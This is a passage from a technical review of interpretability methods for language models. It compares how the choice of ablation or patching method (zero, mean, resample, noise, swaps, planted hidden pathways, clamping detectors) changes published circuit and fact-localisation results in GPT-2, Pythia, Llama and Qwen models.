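Their main evaluation covered 16 networks trained on Tracr programs, including X-Proportion. Training had used only resample ablation, so they also tested these networks with mean and zero ablation. The table gives the largest effect of any single component outside the circuit, measured as the share of outputs that changed by at least 0.05. The second program subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening brackets.

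| Program | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Bracket difference | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The networks appear to follow their circuits under resample and mean ablation, but some components outside the circuit seem essential under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

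The training method suggests a more specific explanation. Training penalises a component outside the circuit for passing on anything that varies between inputs, but not for adding a constant. Later layers can come to rely on that constant, and zero ablation removes it. The circuits in these networks are known only in the sense defined by resample ablation, so tests on them can't show that resample ablation is the correct method.

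Replacing many components at once disrupted the network even under mean ablation. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the X-Proportion circuit, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, although no single component had changed more than 9% of them. With a tolerance of 0.25, 84% of the outputs counted as correct, but that tolerance is loose for outputs between 0 and 1. When training later networks, the researchers replaced random groups of components outside the circuit together, which discourages those components from compensating for each other.

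### Planting a pathway in a trained model

Compiled programs and small purpose-built networks may not resemble language models closely enough to show how interventions go wrong in practice. Liu and Chen therefore tested four trained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B) for pernicious divergence, in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

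The main tasks each have two possible answers. In the agreement task, the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each intervention changes the residual stream at one layer and token position, called the *site*, and succeeds if the model switches to the answer for the paired prompt.

The planted pathway starts in a later layer. Let h be the normalised input to that layer's MLP at the last token, u a chosen direction of length 1, and b a threshold. Each planted unit computes

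activity = max(0, u · h − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · h on any benchmark prompt, so the unit's activity is zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. Suppose u · h never exceeds 3 on the benchmark prompts and b is 3.5. An intervention that raises u · h to 4.5 gives the unit an activity of 1, and the unit then pushes the model towards a particular answer or an unrelated word.

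Each test configuration with planted pathways has 24 such units. Half respond to directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by moving too far in an ordinary direction. The other half respond to directions in which natural activations barely vary. The units reach the output in one of four ways.

- *Silent* pathways use new units that write directly to the residual stream.
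- *Hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the drive over 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 existing neurons and keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. Some configurations had no planted pathways and served as comparisons. The interventions included complete swaps between paired prompts, differences between class averages at various strengths, and directions learned by DAS.

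### Labels and scores

Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off, so they can run every intervention with and without them. An intervention is *pathway-dominated* if the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference in favour of the model's answer. A *wrong-mechanism success* is an intervention that produces the expected answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off.

For example, suppose an intervention gives a logit difference of 4 in favour of the expected answer. If the difference falls to 1.5 without the pathways, they supplied 2.5 of the 4, so the intervention is pathway-dominated. It is not a wrong-mechanism success, because the answer stays the same. If the difference falls to −1, the answer changes, so the intervention is both pathway-dominated and a wrong-mechanism success.

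A detector has to identify these cases without switching anything off. Liu and Chen grade detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to give genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

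### Distance from natural activations

The obvious detector measures how far the changed activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested the distance to the nearest natural activation and a *local-PCA* distance, which is the distance from the activation to a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours. Both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task for every model and every type of pathway, and neither scored above 0.62 on the agreement task.

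On the gender task, successes that used the wrong mechanism were thus usually closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway allows a small, ordinary-looking change to alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. They also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which *reward-lens* uses to flag suspicious patches. Its scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

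Distance measures also wrongly flag harmless changes. In a small synthetic classifier, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful interventions. At those thresholds, the distance measures also flagged 93–100% of the interventions that only moved the activation in directions that don't affect the next layer.

### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose looking at the later layers instead. Their *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* measures how much of the decision disappears when those layers are kept within their usual range. Computing it requires only the model and a set of natural prompts.

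1. Run the natural prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each group, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and the logit difference in its favour, called the *margin*.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer. If a neuron leaves the range, set it to the nearest limit. Work through the layers in order, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the earlier ones.
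4. Compare the two margins:

score = max(0, margin without clamping − margin with clamping) / median natural margin

If clamping lowers the margin from 4 to 1 and the median natural margin is 3, the score is 1, because the part of the margin that depended on unusual activity is as large as the model's typical margin on a natural prompt. A change that the later layers don't use adds nothing to the score. In the synthetic classifier, this test flagged none of the harmless changes.

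The table compares local-PCA distance with two versions of the clamping test. The second version moves each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations before clamping them. Each entry is the range of average AUROCs across the four models and two tasks.

| Planted pathway | Local-PCA distance | Clamping | Surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
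| Hijack | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The scores of 0.82 to 1.00 in the first three rows are less impressive than they look. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the correct label. Hijack and distributed pathways also push individual neurons out of range, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen regard these results as a sanity check.

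In-range pathways are harder to detect. Clamping detected them well only on the agreement task in GPT-2 small, where it scored 0.94. On the three larger models, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70. Scores rose to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B when the surface was fitted first. On the gender task, they were still only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Scores from a single configuration are also unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware with the same code and random seed, the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66. Averages over many configurations are more reliable, though the configurations share prompts and so aren't independent.

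### Optimised interventions find the pathways

DAS searches for the direction that best changes the answer, so it may learn to use a planted pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS with the pathways in place and tested it on held-out pairs. The table gives the share of its successes that were pathway-dominated. "Visible" covers silent, hijack and distributed pathways.

| Model | Gender, visible | Agreement, visible | In-range, either task |
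|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% | 7–17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6–14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25–38% |

DAS relied on visible pathways for most of its successes on gender. It used them less on agreement, where Liu and Chen describe the model's own signal as strong. In-range pathways are the hardest to detect, but DAS rarely used them.

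These results weaken one defence of DAS, in which Wu and colleagues dismissed Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction because it almost never changed the answer. With visible pathways in GPT-2 small, DAS changed the answer on 87–91% of the held-out gender pairs, but mostly through the planted pathways. So high accuracy on new examples doesn't show that a direction belongs to the model's usual mechanism.

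Training DAS on the unmodified model didn't fully prevent the problem. When Liu and Chen applied the directions it learned at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of the normal swap, visible pathways dominated 39–63% of the gender successes in the Pythia models.

They also tested a *restricted* DAS that can't use the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most at the site, or the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model. If these excluded directions contain the whole genuine signal, any success must come from something else. On gender with visible pathways, restricted DAS succeeded in 8–26% of cases, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

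A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS in GPT-2 small. For gender, it cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. The penalty can steer the search towards a genuine mechanism only if the search is allowed to use one.

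### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding the IOI task for all except Pythia-1.4B. They counted how many successful interventions scored above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. For complete swaps, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions scored above 1 in any model and task.

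Restricted DAS also usually passed. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only one main direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction left a success rate of 24–33%, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1, and with four excluded, 47 of 155 and 8 of 69 did. All these were at the last token, after layer 20 of 28. At the same site, no complete swap scored above 1, and only 2 of 808 ordinary DAS successes did.

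These interventions drove normally active neurons beyond their recorded range rather than activating dormant ones. The test shows the same pattern for the planted hijack and distributed pathways. Liu and Chen call the natural pathways candidates because they can't switch one off to confirm its role. Clamping is also an intervention, and later layers may respond to it in ways that exaggerate the loss.

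The recorded ranges are also doubtful because they come from the same narrow set of sentence templates as the interventions. An activation outside a neuron's range for "The keys near the cabinet" might be normal in other text. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a separate set of natural prompts would be a stricter reference.

The low rates for the other interventions need similar caution. Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token and, in the two largest models, only every second later layer. It would probably miss a hidden pathway through attention, through another position or through an unusual combination of ordinary values.

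Planted pathways also can't show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen chose how many to add, how easily an intervention could trigger them and how strongly they would affect the answer, and each choice influences how often DAS uses them. DAS used planted pathways for 81–100% of its gender successes, which shows that optimisation can exploit an effective shortcut when one exists but doesn't tell us how many published DAS results are wrong.

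## Published localisations and circuits measured again

Planted pathways show how an intervention can mislead, but researchers must repeat a published experiment with a different replacement to learn whether its result depends on the original choice. The two findings that have received the most attention are where GPT-2 XL recalls facts and which heads in GPT-2 small perform the IOI task. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and later studies have confirmed some of its conclusions and revised others.

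### Where GPT-2 XL recalls facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that let a model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
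2. Run it again, but add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (here, "The Space Needle"). The model loses some information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one layer and token position. The later layers compute from it as usual.

The *indirect effect* of an activation is the probability of the correct answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Causal tracing is a form of denoising because the replacement activation comes from the clean run, while the noise determines the activations in the rest of the network.

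Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that the model knew, using ten noise samples for each. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and it lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the finding at this earlier site was new.

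Restoring a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that position to their noisy outputs. The lowest layers then lost their effect, which didn't happen when they held the attention blocks instead.

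Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They supported this by editing a single middle-layer MLP to change facts. But Makelov and colleagues later showed that such edits may also work in layers that don't store the fact.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested whether the pattern depended on the noise. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation hardly damaged the prediction, which left little to restore. Uniform noise, and noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, gave smaller but still measurable effects. Adding noise to the token after the subject as well left the results largely unchanged. None of these checks replaced the Space Needle with another landmark instead of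 adding noise.

### Swapping the subject

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared causal tracing with patching between paired prompts on the same facts. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts, where the two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, one pair is about which cities the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are in. For each pair, they ran the model on one prompt and restored clean activations from the other.

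When Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the swap produced no prominent peak there. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. The smaller GPT-2 large also had a more pronounced peak with noise.

Some of that gap may come from how they scaled the logit difference. They divided the amount recovered by the drop from the clean run to the corrupted run. The clean prompts had an average logit difference of 6.85. Each prompt in a pair serves as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so a swap moves the average from 6.85 to −6.85, a drop of 13.7. If noise instead leaves the model with no preference between the two answers, the drop is 6.85, and the same recovered amount gives a score twice as high. Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because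 it affects every layer equally and so wouldn't flatten a peak relative to its neighbours. The peak was also weaker when they measured unscaled probabilities.

The swap also preserves more information than noise does. In another pair of prompts, about which sport Honus Wagner and Don Shula play, both names indicate that the subject is a sports figure. Swapping the names keeps that information, but noise can destroy it. Middle MLPs that help the model identify what kind of thing the subject is could therefore matter under noise but not under a swap. In that case, both results would be valid because they would measure different things.

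Zhang and Nanda also found a case where the contrast reverses, though they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved arithmetic problems followed by a third to complete, and corrupted the numbers in the third. For addition and subtraction, swapping in random numbers gave a sharper peak across MLP layers than adding noise did, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. A researcher therefore can't predict from the corruption method alone which result will look more localised.

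### The last token of the name

The claim about GPT-2 XL is also about a token position, and support for that part depends on the output measure as well as the corruption. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at each token position and summed the effects over all layers. The table gives the total at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
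|---|---|---|
| Swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Changing the measure alters the ratio by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, and changing the corruption by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the last token even has a smaller total than the middle ones. The swap weakens the evidence for a special group of layers but strengthens the evidence for a special token.

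Restoring layers in windows also exaggerates the localisation. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they found at most a weak peak in the middle layers under either corruption. They then compared the effect of restoring each whole window with the sum of its single-layer effects. Under noise, with probability as the measure, the joint effect's peak was 1.40 times as high as the sum's for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Several layers may together perform a computation that none of them can perform alone, so a peak at "layer 16" describes a group of layers around it.

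### An optimal constant instead of noise

Li and Janson replaced the noise in causal tracing with a constant, a fitted embedding for the subject's tokens that carries no information about which subject it was. They fitted it on 60% of a set of factual prompts, choosing the value that let the network perform best after they restored the activations under study. On the remaining prompts, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

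When effects were measured as a share of the lost probability, the constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more clearly than noise did. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% under the constant, while the best five-layer window under noise recovered only 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15–23, which seem to matter little at that position, recovered an average of 1.7% under the constant and 7.0% under noise. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 also stood out individually, each recovering more than 8% alone.

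The constant also made the importance of the last subject token less certain. The table compares restoring five MLP layers at every token of the subject's name with restoring them only at the last token.

| Corruption | All subject tokens | Last subject token only |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Optimal constant | 35.2% | 11.1% |

The last token accounts for more than half of the effect under noise but less than a third under the constant. Li and Janson take this as evidence that earlier tokens matter more than researchers had thought. Meng and colleagues had already noticed individual exceptions where the first word had the decisive effect, namely "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", when the model was asked for the company's location, and "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

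Li and Janson interpret the sharper contrast between layers as greater precision. This interpretation is reasonable but hard to confirm, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL recalls these facts. They also fitted the constant separately for each set of restored activations, so it differed slightly between layers. The retests all show that the height and sharpness of the original peak depend on the corruption. Their results differ for the last subject token, which stands out more under a swap than under noise, and less under an optimal constant.

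*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the noise method to four models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Using noise of three standard deviations, it again found an early site at the last subject token, mostly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer, mostly in attention. This extends the pattern to another kind of model, but it doesn't address the doubts about noise, because the corruption is the same.

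### Heads that stand out in smaller circuits

Zhang and Nanda also compared noise and swaps on IOI in GPT-2 small. They first corrupted only the repeated name. Their swap changed "John gave" to "Mary gave" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which changed the answer to "John". They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. In a second experiment, they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with unrelated names or added noise to them. These are the heads they detected using the logit difference.

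| Corrupted names | Method | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | Swap | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Repeated name | Noise | The same, plus L3H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Names in opening clause | Swap | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Names in opening clause | Noise | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |

Switching between noise and a swap changed the list of detected heads by at most one, but changing which names were corrupted replaced almost all the helpful heads on it. Corrupting the repeated name detected an induction head and three S-inhibition heads, but only one of the three name movers. Corrupting the opening names detected all three name movers and no other helpful heads. This fits the roles that Wang and colleagues gave these heads, because if "Mary" no longer appears in the prompt, only a head that carries the name itself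 can restore it.

Using noise made a larger difference under other output measures. With probability or KL divergence, tests using noise no longer detected L8H10 or L9H9, and they classed L0H10 as harmful. Wang and colleagues had found that L0H10 helps, by signalling that a name occurs twice. When probability was the measure, tests using swaps missed the harmful head L11H10. The original answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the swapped prompt, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Under noise, the probability started at 0.13 and could fall further.

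On Greater-Than, the swap and noise each detected five helpful heads with the logit difference, and three were the same. That is more overlap than Zhang and Nanda suggest when they call the two methods' sets of heads mostly disjoint. Four of the swap's five heads also appear in earlier, more elaborate studies, but noise found only two of those four. Noise also marked three other heads as harmful. On a task about completing Python documentation, noise again gave a longer and less orderly list, although both methods always found the two heads that move the answer to the end of the prompt.

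### The argument for swapping

Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever researchers can construct them, and noise only where no analogous prompt of the same length exists. They argue that a model never receives noisy embeddings in training, so noise may break mechanisms unrelated to the information it removes. Swaps avoid this problem because a swapped prompt is an ordinary input and produces the kind of activations the model normally has.

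Zhang and Nanda argue that noise disrupts the IOI name movers, and they cite the heads' attention as evidence. On clean prompts, these heads give the correct name an average attention of 0.58. A swap keeps this pattern but reverses the names' roles. Under noise, the heads give 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other. But a head that still worked normally might also divide its attention almost evenly if it had lost only the information about which name occurs twice.

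Their next test is more convincing. The name movers depend largely on the S-inhibition heads, so restoring the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads should repair the name movers. After a swap, this restored the full logit difference (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery). After noise, it restored only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Missing information alone doesn't easily explain this, since the same heads could supply everything needed after a swap. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted signals still reach the name movers, but they call the evidence tentative.

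Later work has revised part of this argument. Patching mixes activations from two inputs, so even a swap can take the network outside its natural distribution. Liu and Chen's tests also showed that distance from natural activations is a poor sign of a wrong pathway. Noise results therefore call for caution because noise is unnatural, but this alone doesn't show that a particular result is wrong.

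Zhang and Nanda studied only denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the same heads can rank very differently under noising, so following the advice to swap doesn't give a unique ranking.

### The IOI circuit's 87%

A faithfulness score involves many replacements at once, so there are more choices to vary. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two identical. They then took the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had published with a score of 87%, and changed one choice at a time.

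| Choice | Options compared | Option with the higher score | Part of the intervention distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement rule | Mean or resample | Mean | Yes |
| ABC prompts in each mean | Few or many | Many | Yes |
| What to ablate | Heads or connections | Connections | No |
| Where to ablate | Everywhere, or everywhere except the circuit's listed positions | Except listed positions | No |
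| Clean sentences | Answer named first or second | Second | No |
| Averaging | Percentage of the averages, or average of the percentages | Average of the percentages | No |

Resample ablation consistently gave lower scores than mean ablation over 100 ABC prompts. The difference was statistically significant for ablating heads (p = 0.00001) but not for ablating connections. The score also rises when the mean covers more ABC prompts (see the first section), so this circuit could score above 87% under mean ablation even if every other choice stays the same.

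Li and Janson later found a gap in the same direction between circuits they optimised separately for each ablation rule. Loss was lower with mean ablation than with resampling on both tasks, but the gap was much larger on IOI (0.264 against 1.779) than on Greater-Than (0.033 against 0.056).

Ablating heads and ablating connections test different hypotheses about a circuit. Wang and colleagues specified both a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested the circuit by ablating heads. Each head in the circuit could therefore still receive the normal output of every other head in it, including along connections that the circuit doesn't list. Ablating connections removes those extra routes, and Miller and colleagues argue that doing so at the listed token positions best represents the published hypothesis. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the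 isolated circuit typically favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, so a score above 100% is not better than one of 100%. Such a score suggests that the test has removed something that normally works against the correct answer. Miller and colleagues point out that scores above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

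### Averages that hide individual prompts

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference varies between prompts. Suppose the full model's difference is 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 5. Both average 4, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 300% and 71%, which average 186%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages. Neither method is wrong, but averaging the percentages gives great weight to prompts on which the model barely prefers either name. A few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

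Even without those extremes, individual scores vary widely. Miller and colleagues report an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the prompts) of up to 50%. An average near 100% can therefore include both prompts on which the circuit is much too strong and prompts on which it is much too weak. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Wang and colleagues had their own evidence that an average score can't identify the right circuit. A simpler circuit they tested, without the negative and backup name movers, had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while their complete circuit's differed by 0.46. They preferred the complete circuit because it behaved more like the model when they removed further heads from both. But a search for the most damaging combinations of heads to remove found some for which the complete circuit and the model differed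 by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

The order of the names has a similar effect. The circuit scored consistently higher when the answer, Mary, was the second name, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than when it was the first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The published score mixes both forms, so it also depends on their proportions.

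### Two more circuits

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a circuit for Python documentation. The model, a transformer with four layers of attention and no MLPs, has to name the next argument of a function. The circuit's discoverers scored it by how often it gave the correct answer, and tested it by ablating heads at all positions with activations from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, mean ablation gave a much better score than resampling. Scores fell sharply when they restricted the circuit to its listed token positions. This suggests that the drop occurred because the circuit relies on computation at positions its description leaves out, and not because of the replacement activations.

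The third case shows most clearly how a replacement can insert information. Pythia-2.8B must predict whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each clean prompt is paired with one about an athlete who plays a different sport. Miller and colleagues call a replacement from the paired prompt "resample ablation", but in the terms used here it is a counterfactual ablation. They measured how often the model ranked the correct sport above the other two.

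Ablating the entire model with averages gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Ablating it with the partner's activations gave 0%. Removing all information about the athlete should reduce accuracy to chance, so a score of 0% means that the model received evidence for a wrong answer, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. The circuit also scored 0% with the partner's activations, but did much better with averages.

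The 0% score means that the proposed circuit can't outweigh contrary evidence from the rest of the network, which is harder than naming the sport when the rest of the network is neutral. The score doesn't refute the original study, whose aim was to find where the model recalls an athlete's sport, not to describe a complete circuit.

### Does the ablation determine the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a best circuit requires specifying the ablation and the output measure as well as the set of prompts, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit must do. Their clearest example is the positional edge in compiled programs. They apply the same reasoning to IOI circuits, where the circuit has to compute that a name comes next under zero ablation but is given that information under mean ablation.

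In an online discussion of these results, one reader objected that the contrast between zero and mean ablation is misleading, because mean ablation is undefined until the researcher chooses a dataset. The reader argued that an average over ordinary web text would not lead the model to expect a name in particular, so it should test the same ability as zero ablation. The researchers accepted this correction, which shifts the emphasis from the ablation rule to the reference inputs. ABC prompts lead the model to expect a name because they all contain names in the same places, not because of the averaging.

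Another reader argued that a sufficiently clear question has only one correct ablation. For example, a study of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation, because any other ablation gives the circuit information it did not compute. The researchers replied that this was what they had meant. The two positions are compatible, because if the ablation determines the task, choosing a task also rules out most ablations.

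A clear question determines which information the replacement should remove, and so which reference inputs to use, but it may not determine the rule for computing the replacement from them, so more than one method may remain. Mean and resample ablation over ABC prompts both remove the original names and the repetition, yet the IOI circuit scores differently under each. The same reader suggested that mean ablation only approximates running the network on every reference input and averaging the outputs, using less compute. The two can differ in a nonlinear network.

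The researchers defended mean ablation by arguing that a resampled activation pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Averaging over many draws helps if the draws push in different directions. It doesn't help in the sports task, where every partner plays a different sport from the athlete, so no draw supports the correct answer. For this task, the researcher has to decide whether the circuit should name the sport without help, which mean ablation tests, or despite activations that favour another sport, which using the partner's activations tests.

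## Studies that compare several replacements side by side

Most of the retests in the previous section were of other groups' findings. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead repeated their own experiments with a second ablation method. Large effects in a few components generally persisted, but the exact sizes of effects and their margins over a control were less stable.

Four of these studies compare zero and mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looks for *units* (single values in the residual stream) that respond to grammatical errors. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for attention heads that a model needs for one skill, such as mathematics. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether different tasks have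 different circuits. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) studies factual recall by comparing the effects of swapping and deleting the same component's activation.

| Subject | Models | Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Seven, 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters | Accuracy lost, selected units | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Grammar | The same | Accuracy lost, random units | 1.68 | 5.82 |
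| Word problems (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy lost, five heads | 40.6 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy lost, the same heads | 60.2 | 55.4 |
| Six tasks, circuits of heads and MLP blocks | Five, 2 to 4 billion parameters | Specificity gap | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Six tasks, circuits of neurons | The same | Specificity gap | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Factual recall, first MLP block | GPT-2 small | Swap effect minus ablation effect | +0.092 | +0.067 |

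All rows except the last are in percentage points of accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how much performance on a task drops when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate another task's circuit.

### Large effects in a few heads

Bair and colleagues' result changed least. To find "math heads" in Llama-3.1-8B, they zero-ablated 100 random subsets of its 1,024 heads, each containing about 2% of them, and measured accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems after each ablation. They then estimated each head's contribution with a linear regression that pushes most of the estimates to zero, and chose the five heads with the largest estimated contributions.

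Ablating those five heads lowered the model's GSM8K score of 78.5 by about 40 points with either zero or mean ablation. The two methods differed by 4.3 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result (6.8 and 5.9). Both reduced average accuracy on four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, and did not lower the arithmetic score.

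The damage was also very concentrated. In one run, a single head accounted for 28.1 of the 48.4 points lost. When an effect is that large, the choice of replacement could add or remove a few points without changing the conclusion.

The search used only zero ablation, though. The comparison shows that the heads it found also matter under mean ablation, but a search with mean ablation might have found a different set of five.

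The comparison also left out the heads on which the two methods would most likely disagree. Bair and colleagues set aside a few *universal heads*, whose removal damages performance on almost every task. Zero-ablating one of them, in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered scores by 47.0 points on coding and 13.2 on the general benchmarks. This head attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, and none come before the marker, so the model computes the same state for it in every prompt. The head therefore probably writes nearly the same vector each time. Mean ablation would preserve that vector and might do little harm.

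### The margin over random units

The grammar study shows that a result can hold even when most of the evidence for it disappears. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence. They used half the pairs to select the 1% of units whose activation strength differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. They then ablated those units and measured, on the other half, how often the model still gave the correct sentence the higher probability.

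Ablating the selected units did about the same damage with either method, but ablating random units did more than three times as much damage under mean ablation as under zero ablation. Ablating selected units still did more damage than ablating random ones, but the margin shrank from 5.93 points (4.5 times as much damage) under zero ablation to 2.06 points (1.4 times as much) under mean ablation.

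The number of ablated units has a similar effect. When 5% of the units were zero-ablated instead of 1%, ablating the selected units caused a drop of 15.17 points and ablating random ones a drop of 12.72, so the margin again fell to about two points.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also correlated the damage from the two ablations. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for five of the seven models, 0.766 for Gemma, and 0.541 for GPT-2 XL. They attribute this pattern to the size of the means, which were around 0.0001 or smaller in the five models but often far from zero in GPT-2 XL.

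That explanation makes the high correlations much weaker evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't matter. Replacing an activation with 0.0001 is practically the same as replacing it with zero, so the comparison hardly tested the choice in those five models. The results diverged in the models where the choice could matter. If random units in the five models also responded alike to both ablations, Gemma and GPT-2 XL must account for almost the entire rise in the random control, roughly 14 points each.

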